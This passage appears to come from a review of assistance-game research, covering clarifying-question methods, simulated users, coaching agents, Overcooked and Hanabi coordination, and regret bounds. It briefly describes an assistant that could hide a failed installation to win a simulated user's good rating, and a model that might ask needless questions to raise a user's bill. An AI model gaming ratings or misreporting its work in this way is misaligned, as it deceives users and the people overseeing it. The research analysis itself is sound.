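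In another game, the assistant dug out the middle of the foundation after watching the human mark its edge. In a third, it continued a roof the human had started, freeing the human to work on something else. The paper describes some of this behaviour as understanding *pragmatic* communication. It doesn't test whether the assistant expected people to teach it, and marking the edge first may simply be how people like to build.

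### When the goal isn't a blueprint

The participants knew exactly what they wanted because they could see it on the screen. Someone designing their own house may not know how high the walls should be until they see them, and may change their mind about the roof. In the building game, θ is complete from the start and never changes, so the assistant would treat a change of mind as the correction of an error.

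*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes *open-universe assistance games* for such cases. The assistant keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, and a language model adds and revises goals as the conversation goes on. In three text-based domains, assistants that tracked goals this way matched people's preferences better than those that relied on the conversation alone. People can also read and correct the written goals, although the experiments didn't test such corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues' own plan for language models would treat chat messages as the players' actions.

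A more radical option is to do without the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, meaning the influence the user's actions have over what happens next. A programmer typing routine code has little of this influence, because anyone could predict the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

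To find the stopping point, Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of text in programs that people had written. They multiplied the probabilities and ended the suggestion before the product fell below a threshold. If the first four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

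In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The method needs no simulated human and no record of anyone's goals. It suits code better than it would suit Minecraft because the text of a program has a fixed order, so the problem of the 20 wall blocks rarely comes up. But the assistant never infers what the program is for, so it can't help with the parts that depend on its purpose.

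### When help gets in the way of learning

The assistant in the building game is rewarded for finished blocks, not for helping the human become a better builder. The human's improvement does matter in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, where Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach can take over part of the controls, but people may never learn to fly if it prevents every crash.

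In their model the hidden quantity θ is the learner's skill, which changes with practice. The learner's reward is how well the drone flies with the coach's help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would fly from that moment on if the coach stopped helping. Wang and colleagues point out that methods such as AssistanceZero don't apply directly, because those methods require both players to have the same reward.

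Much like Laidlaw and colleagues, they made the problem manageable by replacing the human with a fixed model. Their simulated learner is noisily rational, with a β that rises with skill, and has some probability of improving after each success or failure. Skilled learners gain more from failures than beginners do. The coach learned when to steer and when to let the learner make a mistake.

In a study with 33 people, learners who trained with this coach for 40 minutes cut their lap times by 27.9 percent on average. Learners with two other AI coaches cut theirs by 11.3 and 6.2 percent.

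Wang and colleagues say that coaching is fundamentally a game between players with different objectives, but that claim depends on what they count as the learner's reward. Someone who signs up for flying lessons presumably wants to be able to fly alone. If θ included that wish, the coach and the learner would share a goal, and letting the learner crash in the simulator could be the most helpful choice. If someone only wants a drone to film a wedding, the same coach would be pursuing an aim that person doesn't have.

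## Language assistants that decide whether to ask or act

The Minecraft assistant had no way to ask how high the walls should be. A chat assistant can ask, but every question takes some of the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes conversation as an assistance game and presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when a question is worth asking.

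### A conversation as a game

In a *conversational assistance game*, the state is everything the user and the assistant have written so far, plus any part of the outside world the assistant can affect, such as a kitchen or a folder of code. The two players take turns, and the user goes first with a request. The assistant can respond with a question or an action, and answering the request counts as an action.

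Here θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language, and the request reveals only part of it. Both players receive the value of the final result under θ, minus a penalty for the effort of reading questions, writing answers and dealing with a wrong action. The user can set this penalty, and the assistant knows what it is.

In some games the assistant's action ends the conversation, while in others the user decides when to stop and can correct a bad answer first. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the assistant's answer was final, so it left out corrections, which are one of the main ways people tell a chatbot what they meant.

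Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to simulate the user. This fixes the user's policy and turns the game into a POMDP, as in Minecraft. Existing POMDP methods can't handle intents and actions written in free text, so REVOIR approximates the solution by looking one question ahead.

### From a vague request to a decision

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR handles the request by prompting a language model, with no extra training:

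1. The model lists five intents that might lie behind the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing the scores by their total gives the belief.
2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each intent. The average, weighted by the belief, is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes five questions. For each question and each intent, it writes the reply a user with that intent would give, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, minus the costs, is the value of asking.
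4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

The *value of information* of a question is the improvement in the result that the assistant expects from hearing the reply.

Bayes' rule would use the probability of the user's words under each intent. Language models can compute these probabilities, but the values often change with typos or text length, so REVOIR uses the 0-to-10 scores instead. Its belief is therefore only as good as the model's judgement of what fits. An intent the model never lists gets no weight.

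### When a question is worth its cost

Say that the belief is 70 percent for the 1947 film and 30 percent for the remake. A right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. A question costs c, and the user's reply settles the matter. If the assistant's answer ends the exchange:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- asking: 10 − c

The assistant should ask if a question costs less than 3. Now suppose that the user can correct a wrong answer at a cost of k, after which the assistant gets it right:

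- acting: 7 + 0.3 × (10 − k) = 10 − 0.3k
- asking: 10 − c

Every user has to answer the question, but only 30 percent would have to make a correction, so asking is now better only if a correction is more than three times as much trouble as a question (c < 0.3k). For a film title it probably isn't. If the mistake is a deleted folder, k includes the lost files, and the assistant should ask.

This calculation assumes that users notice mistakes, but someone who doesn't know who played Santa may accept the wrong actor. If users correct only half of wrong answers and k is 1, acting has an expected value of 7 + 0.15 × 9 = 8.35, so asking is better whenever the penalty for a question is below 1.65. If users corrected every wrong answer, the threshold would be 0.3.

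The assistant could also name both actors. If that answer is worth 9 because it takes longer to read, asking is better only when the penalty for a question is less than 1. The reward depends on the result, so the assistant can sometimes do well without learning θ.

Many earlier methods instead choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the intent. Suppose the user certainly means the 1947 film, and wants the name either for a pub quiz (70 percent) or for a school essay (30 percent). Asking about the purpose would remove 0.88 bits of uncertainty, as much as asking about the two films. But the question's value of information is zero, because the assistant would answer Edmund Gwenn in either case.

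REVOIR looks only one question ahead, a weakness that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are four equally likely intents, a general answer is worth 6 for all of them, and a specific answer is worth 10 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. One yes-or-no question leaves two intents, so a specific answer is worth only 5 on average and the assistant would still give the general one. Two questions would identify the intent and raise the value to 10, so asking both is worthwhile if the penalty for each is less than 2. But REVOIR gives the first question a value of zero and never asks it.

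REVOIR assumes that the assistant will learn nothing after the next reply. Hindsight optimisation, which guided the robot arm, made the opposite assumption. The robot also failed to ask, because the method assumed that it would learn everything after its next move.

### Tests on ambiguous questions

The first set of tests used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. One language model played the user and knew the intended meaning, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

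Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other methods. *ReAct*, a common way to build agents, has the model write out its reasoning before each step and leaves the choice between asking and answering to the model. A threshold method uses REVOIR's belief but keeps asking until the uncertainty is low enough. A third, REIGN, is REVOIR with information gain in place of the value of information. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with REVOIR and REIGN allowed the same message lengths before costs began:

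| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections when the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The interactive methods have similar scores. An agent that was shown the right answer and put it into its own words scored only 0.619, so there was little room to do better. On this small model, REVOIR is hardly more accurate than ReAct. Its advantage is that when corrections became possible, it cut its questions from 4.0 to 1.7 and relied on 1.3 corrections, as the worked example recommends, while the other three interactive methods asked more questions. With the tightest limits on message length, however, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

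On two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. REIGN and the threshold method scored nearly as high as REVOIR but asked more questions.

Nine people checked the simulated user by reading finished conversations and saying whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it had rejected, so it was probably stricter than a real user. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user give unhelpful replies to a fifth of the questions, such as "I don't remember exactly", the main results held.

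### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

In the second set of tests, called ADAPT, the assistant prepares meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Here θ is a list of preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

Some of the simulated users were familiar, meaning that their preferences had appeared in the training data or in examples given to the assistant, and the rest were new. Apart from REVOIR's, the figures come from the benchmark's original 2025 paper:

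| Method | Preferences met, familiar users | Preferences met, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the policy fine-tuned for this task, which satisfied about 44 percent. The result for new users is fairer because the examples included the familiar users' own preferences. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other methods could ask as they cooked.

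Good questions explain only part of this. Without examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct when each of its guesses was a complete list of preferences, satisfying 33 to 36 percent of preferences. It reached about 50 percent only when it kept a separate probability for each one. With separate probabilities, an assistant can ask about milk without first guessing everything else the person might want. The Minecraft assistant did much the same when it predicted a house one cell at a time.

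### More reasoning, fewer questions

Longer reasoning does not necessarily help a language model decide when to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very little clarification, and its scores did not rise steadily with effort. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they had already interpreted it.

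Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by covering several versions in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than all the interactive methods. This was partly because the scoring did not penalise length, so naming everyone was worth almost 10 on the worked example's scale.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought for problems that lacked necessary information than for solvable ones, while people put in about the same effort for both. Training that rewarded brief reasoning about whether a problem was complete made the models better at declining to answer and shortened their reasoning by 44 percent on average. *Reasoning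 While Asking* (2026) calls the habit of reasoning on despite missing information "blind self-thinking" and trains models to stop and ask the user a question.

Language models detect that a problem lacks information more reliably than they identify which facts to ask for. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models asked how many facts a problem lacked almost never answered "none" when some were missing. But when two facts were missing, no model identified exactly the right ones more than 40 percent of the time, and when three were missing, the best rate was below 20 percent.

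Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. On the long tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. An instruction to ask more would therefore help some models and make others worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in programming tasks, unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's working context with irrelevant replies.

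### Training a model inside the game

REVOIR repeats its simulations at every turn, so on Llama-3.1-8B it processed four to eight times as much text as plain ReAct. A developer could instead train a model to make good choices directly. *AssistanceZero* ends by proposing this as a replacement for RLHF. The values of θ would come from a large collection of descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the user, and another would use the task description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation.

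Since the reward comes at the end, asking a question can still increase the reward even if it delays the answer, whereas in RLHF replies are typically scored one at a time. The judge also knows θ, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it fooled the judge too. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, including some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

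M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did something similar for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

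They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 such requests. The model tried each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more details than the average for that request. Details that every attempt could guess from the request alone raised the average too, so guessing them gave no advantage and training favoured attempts with better questions. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without asking questions, the trained model recovered 13.6 percent and the untrained model 14.8 percent, so training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

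In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with each model. The trained model helped them match the photographs significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time.

These results show that a model can learn what to ask. They provide less evidence that it can learn when to stop, because in both the training and the human study the assistant asked a question every turn until it reached the limit or the user chose to stop. When the trained models could stop on their own in simulation, they usually asked too little and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Their questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The reward included no penalty for asking a question, so the training didn't teach the model to weigh a long question against the user's patience.

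Contrary to what M R and colleagues expected, training with a user who might quit at any moment did not teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient simulated users, that assistant recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the one trained with a patient user.

### The trouble with simulated users

Training of this kind needs far more conversations than people could supply, so its results depend heavily on the simulated user. In the user study described earlier, training helped when the user model was fitted to real messages but not when it was role-playing. The study, published in May 2026, also tested more refined kinds of role-play.

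Suh and colleagues built every simulated user in the main comparison from one 14-billion-parameter model and trained a copy of the same small assistant with each. They then gave the assistants 1,024 tasks from WildBench, a benchmark made from real conversations, in which each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements:

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
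| Role-playing model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model after a real user's opening message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with a persona, such as "impatient" | 57.7% |
| Model fitted to real messages | 61.5% |
| Larger model fitted to real messages | 64.8% |

Each step toward realism helped, but role-play never did as well as real data. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fitted user 57 percent of the time.

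Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable because they cooperate and write tidy messages, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. The choice of simulated user made the largest difference in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Those tasks tend to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the exchange with the user.

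All these assistants received their rewards from separate judge models. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had the simulated user supply the reward instead. Before each new message, it writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply and rates the reply from 1 to 5. To train the simulated user, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what users were thinking at each turn of real conversations.

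The ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with human ratings of 909 conversations, depending on the size of the model, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes. For the largest size, the improvement was not statistically significant.

They then trained a small assistant in five ways. Before training, it met 28.8 percent of WildBench requirements. After training with the new simulated user, it met 41.4 percent when that user supplied the ratings and 41.1 percent when a separate judge did. Omitting the judge cut the computation by more than half.

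But the assistant reached 39.8 percent with a plain role-playing user and a judge, so realism added less than two points, far less than in the May study. One likely reason is that all five versions began with a real user's opening message, which had already helped Suh and colleagues' role-playing model. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people.

Using ratings as the reward also changes the game's objective. The reward in the *AssistanceZero* proposal depends on whether the assistant completed the task, whereas in this method it depends on whether a simulated user is pleased. Naous and colleagues deliberately restricted that user's thoughts to things a real user could notice, so an assistant that hid a failed installation could earn a good rating, as it could from the human raters in RLHF. Rewarding ratings therefore removes the protection that a judge with access to θ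 was meant to provide.

### Separate payoffs for the user and the model

Every method so far is meant to serve one shared goal, even where the reward measures it badly. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the user and the language model different payoffs. In its example, the user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the model can answer, ask for clarification, or answer and add a follow-up question. If the user is vague and the model only answers, each gets 1 point, and neither can gain by changing only their own choice. If the user gives details and the model answers and adds a follow-up question, each gets 3 points.

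Zhu and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but they also describe the second outcome as the best for both players. Neither player would then gain by abandoning that outcome, which would make this a coordination problem. Their model is supposed to lead the user to that outcome by asking a clarifying question and accepting a lower payoff for one turn.

Before it responds, a GTAlign model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user, then picks the option that is best for the two together. Its training reward is √(U × L), where U is the user's payoff and L is the model's, which favors balanced payoffs. For example, payoffs of 0.9 for the user and 0.1 for the model have a higher sum than 0.45 for each, but they earn a reward of only 0.3, compared with 0.45.

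U combines the quality of the answer with penalties for length and slow reasoning. L is weighted 40 percent on quality, 20 percent on length, and 40 percent on whether the model filled in its payoff table properly. Calling L the model's "welfare" therefore overstates what it measures, since much of the score depends on following the required format.

Zhu and colleagues compared the formula with three other rewards: U alone, L alone, and an equally weighted sum of the two. GTAlign had the highest √(U × L), which it was trained to maximise, on all four test sets. Surprisingly, it also had a higher sum of U and L than the model trained on that sum. That model evidently hadn't found the best policy for its own reward, so some of GTAlign's advantage may come from its reward being easier to learn from.

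The separate payoffs made little difference to the choice between asking and answering. GTAlign handled 94 percent of ambiguous questions appropriately and gave helpful answers to 92 percent of clear ones, compared with 91 and 92 percent when training used only the user's payoff. For the original model, the figures were 4 and 14 percent.

The second payoff can represent the interests of the company that runs the model. Under a flat subscription, the company saves money when answers are short. If customers pay by the word, the company earns more from long answers, though customers want short ones. Zhu and colleagues show that a provider can pause the model after it has written its payoff table, change the numbers to suit the pricing, and let it continue. In their example, switching to pay-per-use pricing makes the model answer directly instead of asking a clarifying question.

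There the change spares the user a burden, and REVOIR would respond in the same way if a user raised the penalty for asking a question. But a provider could just as easily edit the table in its own favour, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of manipulation. In a conversational assistance game, the reward does not include the company's revenue, so an assistant that asked extra questions to increase the bill would be acting suboptimally.

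## Partners who must learn each other's conventions

The assistants described so far had to find out what someone wanted. Two players who both know the goal can still get in each other's way. In *Overcooked*, a video game that researchers have simplified for experiments, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. There is no hidden θ, but neither cook knows the other's habits, such as which way they walk around the counter or which pot they fill first.

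*Conventions* are habits that partners come to rely on. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) follow the philosopher David Lewis in describing conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. The tea drinker's lemon in the first kitchen example worked through such a convention.

### Why practising with a copy isn't enough

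AlphaZero learned Go through *self-play*, in which an agent practises a game with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this method can fail when the players are on the same side.

In a competitive game, an agent can plan for its opponent's strongest reply. In one example, it picks a move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In a common-payoff game, the agent relies on its partner to play well. It chooses a move that could earn both players 8, but the human doesn't make the move it expected, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

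A team can do badly even when the partner makes no mistake. Suppose two cooks carry onions around a ring-shaped corridor. They deliver 10 soups if they go the same way round, but only 4 if they go opposite ways, because they keep colliding. An agent trained by self-play may learn always to go clockwise or always to go anticlockwise, depending on chance events early in training. Either habit yields 10 soups when the agent is paired with a copy of itself, but an average of 7 with a person who is equally likely to go either way.

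An agent that paused to see where its partner was heading might lose one soup and deliver 9 with any partner. An agent trained by self-play never learns to pause, because it can already predict where a copy of itself will go, and pausing only lowers the score from 10 to 9. The agent has exactly the same reward as the person, but it fails because it has learned a poor model of humans, in which they act as it does.

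### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and used behaviour cloning to fit a simulated human to each half. One was an agent's training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in tests.

In most kitchens, an agent trained from the start with a competent simulated human never learned to cook, because the simulated human earned the reward for both of them. Carroll and colleagues therefore began training with self-play and gradually introduced the simulated human.

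In simulation, agents trained only with other agents did very well with their usual partners and far worse with the unfamiliar human model. The agent trained with a human model did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and assigned each to one of three agents, trained by self-play, with a small population of other agents, or with the human model. Each person played in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

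These results leave out 41 games, mostly ones in which people watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play is not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

Self-play agents did better with people than with simulated humans, probably because real people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to stand aside. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The cloned human model never changed its habits, so the agent trained with it could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

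Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that a clumsy simulated human helps simply because it exposes the agent to more varied situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work shows that variety can help a great deal. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents without human recordings. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, trains an agent with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training, when they were still unskilled.

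Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied kitchens as well as varied partners. The agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the five had trained with human recordings, so the study doesn't show whether such recordings would improve the agent further.

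### High scores without much teamwork

A team can score well even when the agent barely cooperates, because a capable person can make the soup alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) measures how much the two cooks depend on each other's actions. It looks for pairs of actions in which one cook's action creates a condition that the other's requires, such as one cook putting an onion on the counter and the other picking it up. This pair is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks don't just hand it back and forth.

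In one study, 36 people played a cooking game with agents trained by four methods, including fictitious co-play (FCP). In the Counter Circuit kitchen, either cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across the counter is faster. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither can make soup without the other.

| Agent | Points, Counter Circuit | Constructive pairs | Human's attempts ignored | Points, Forced Coordination | Constructive pairs | Human's attempts ignored |
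|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The number of constructive pairs correlated with the score at 0.81 where cooperation was necessary, but at only 0.19 where it was optional.

An "attempt" here is any action that could set up a step for the partner, so the count probably includes some onions that people put down for other reasons. A test in Counter Circuit avoided this problem by using a scripted partner that always passed onions across the counter. The four agents still ignored 76 to 100 percent of them, and two of the teams delivered nothing. The lower percentages in Forced Coordination don't show that the agents recognised an offer of help, since they had no other way to get what they needed.

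In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive pairs to the training reward. Three of the methods then produced agents that cooperated more and scored about the same on the task. The bonus changes the shared objective, as does the reward for the Minecraft assistant's own blocks. An agent could earn the bonus by passing an onion to its partner when carrying it would have been quicker.

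### Conventions that people write down

Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, can see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. A hint states only which of a player's cards have a certain colour or number, but experienced players infer more from it. To measure how much more, Fukushima and Puphal used the rules, the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability that each played card would fail. They then compared these probabilities with how often such plays failed.

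In 425 games from an online community, people failed 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone. For agents trained to read hints almost literally, the improvement was less than 2 points. Adding further levels of agents, each trained to interpret the level below, raised it to 22 points, much as the pragmatic robot in the block game builds on a literal one. Most of the remaining difference between people and agents came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they describe, which no level of agent had learned to use well. Heavier use of conventions doesn't mean better play, however, since the agents at the highest level scored 24.2 and the average human team scored 18.5.

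The community teaches its conventions from a written guide, which lets newcomers play with strangers straight away. The guide can also help language models write programs that do this. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a program that plays well with unknown partners. The models could test each program only by having it play with copies of itself. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points with a bot that follows the community's conventions, and 20.3 when the model was given the guide, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The best earlier method without the guide scored 5.6.

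The language models also did well in a harder version of Overcooked, where there was no guide. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with themselves and 36 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 and 191 respectively. Part of the reason may be that the models, like human strangers, share background knowledge, which they get from their training. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six test kitchens and the programs also worked well together in two new ones.

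Chirra and colleagues tested these programs with each other and with bots, and warn against treating the results as evidence about working with people. In a 40-player study reported in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, partly because the people differed in how well they knew the game.

### A new preference every round

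Overcooked removes the hidden preference in order to study habits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and co-workers put the preference back and ask how two players can develop a convention while they play. Their game has T rounds, each with three steps:

1. The human sees the current preference θ and acts.
2. The assistant sees the human's action, but not θ, and responds.
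3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

Suppose that each morning someone in bed wants one of six things, all equally likely. The person can ring a bell once or twice, and a robot then brings one of three trays. The person and the robot each get a reward of 1 if the wanted thing is on the tray.

| Tray | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Tea, coffee, milk, juice |
| B | Tea, coffee, soup |
| C | Milk, juice, toast |

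The two best conventions are one ring for tray B and two for tray C, or the reverse. Either earns 1 every morning, but neither player knows at the start which one the other will adopt.

*Assistance regret* measures how much the players lose while they work this out. It is the gap between a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same mornings and what the players really earned:

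regret = α × max over (π_H, π_A) of Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ (reward earned in round t)

If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and α is 0.63, the players' benchmark is 567, so earning 500 leaves them with a regret of 67. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round approaches zero, so in the long run the players earn at least the fraction α of the best possible reward.

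### Too many conventions to check

One obstacle is the number of possible conventions. If the human has 10 possible preferences and each player has 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰ human policies and 5⁵ assistant policies, which make 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

Most of these pairs are easy to rule out. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best response is to pick the most rewarding action for each preference, so it is enough to search the 3,125 assistant policies. But that number also grows rapidly, reaching about 10²⁶ with 20 actions for each player.

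The search becomes manageable because an assistant policy works like a menu from which the human chooses, and menus have diminishing returns, a property mathematicians call *submodularity*. Tray A alone serves four of the six wishes, but if tray B is already on the menu, adding A serves only two more, milk and juice. Even with this property, the obvious method of starting with the largest tray isn't optimal, because A plus either B or C serves only five wishes.

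Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an existing method that first allows fractional choices, as if one ring could bring half of tray B and half of tray C. A good fractional plan is easy to find, and the method then rounds it at random to whole trays. A simple version of this rounding shows where the figure of 1 − 1/e comes from. Suppose there are k signals and the fractional plan gives each one a 1/k share of a tray with soup, so that the shares add up to one full serving. If the robot picks a whole tray for each signal separately, the probability that no signal brings soup is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 25 percent for two signals, 33 percent for five, and never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The person who wants soup can therefore get it at least 63 percent of the time.

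A bigger version of the breakfast game shows why no efficient method is likely to guarantee a larger fraction in every game. With hundreds of trays and dozens of signals, finding the best convention means choosing a few dozen trays that together cover as many wishes as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. An efficient learning method with a better guarantee could solve such problems by running on simulated mornings. Since the method may use random choices, this would imply that RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a limited, one-sided chance of error. The limit applies to the hardest games, and in an easy one like the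 breakfast example the players may well find the best convention.

### Learning separately

The other obstacle is that nobody can choose both policies at once. The human knows θ and can work out the reward that every pair of actions would have produced, but the robot sees only the bell and the reward for the tray it brought.

In the solution, the human privately computes a good pair of policies from past preferences and plays the human half of it. For each signal, the robot records how well each tray has done. Whenever the human changes plan, the robot must relearn which trays the signals call for, so the human should change plan rarely and the robot should adapt quickly.

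The proof adds two losses, the regret of the human's plan and the robot's loss while it catches up with changes to that plan. If we hold the sizes of the players' action sets fixed and ignore logarithms, the plan's regret grows as √T and the plan changes about √T times. A good adaptive robot loses about √(T × p) when the plan changes p times. With p = √T, the robot loses about T^(3/4), which dominates the total.

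If the players agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows only as √T. The human uses the code to announce each new plan through a sequence of actions, so the robot doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. With 5 available actions, a sequence of five is enough to identify any of the robot's 3,125 policies. The code serves the same purpose as the Hanabi guide. No method can improve on √T except by logarithmic factors.

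| Rounds | T^(3/4) per round | √T per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

These figures show only the rate of improvement. The full bounds also grow with the number of actions and include logarithms and an unstated constant. If that constant is 1 and each player has five actions, the bounds guarantee nothing until about two trillion rounds without a code, or about 260 million rounds with a code. Real learning could be much faster than these worst-case bounds, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be.

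The human in the model must also follow a prescribed algorithm, and their plan depends only on past preferences, never on what the robot did. In the breakfast game, someone whose plan is to ring once for soup must keep doing so even if the robot keeps bringing the wrong tray. The people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, by contrast, changed their behaviour within a single game. If both players adapt at once, each may keep abandoning a convention just as the other learns it.

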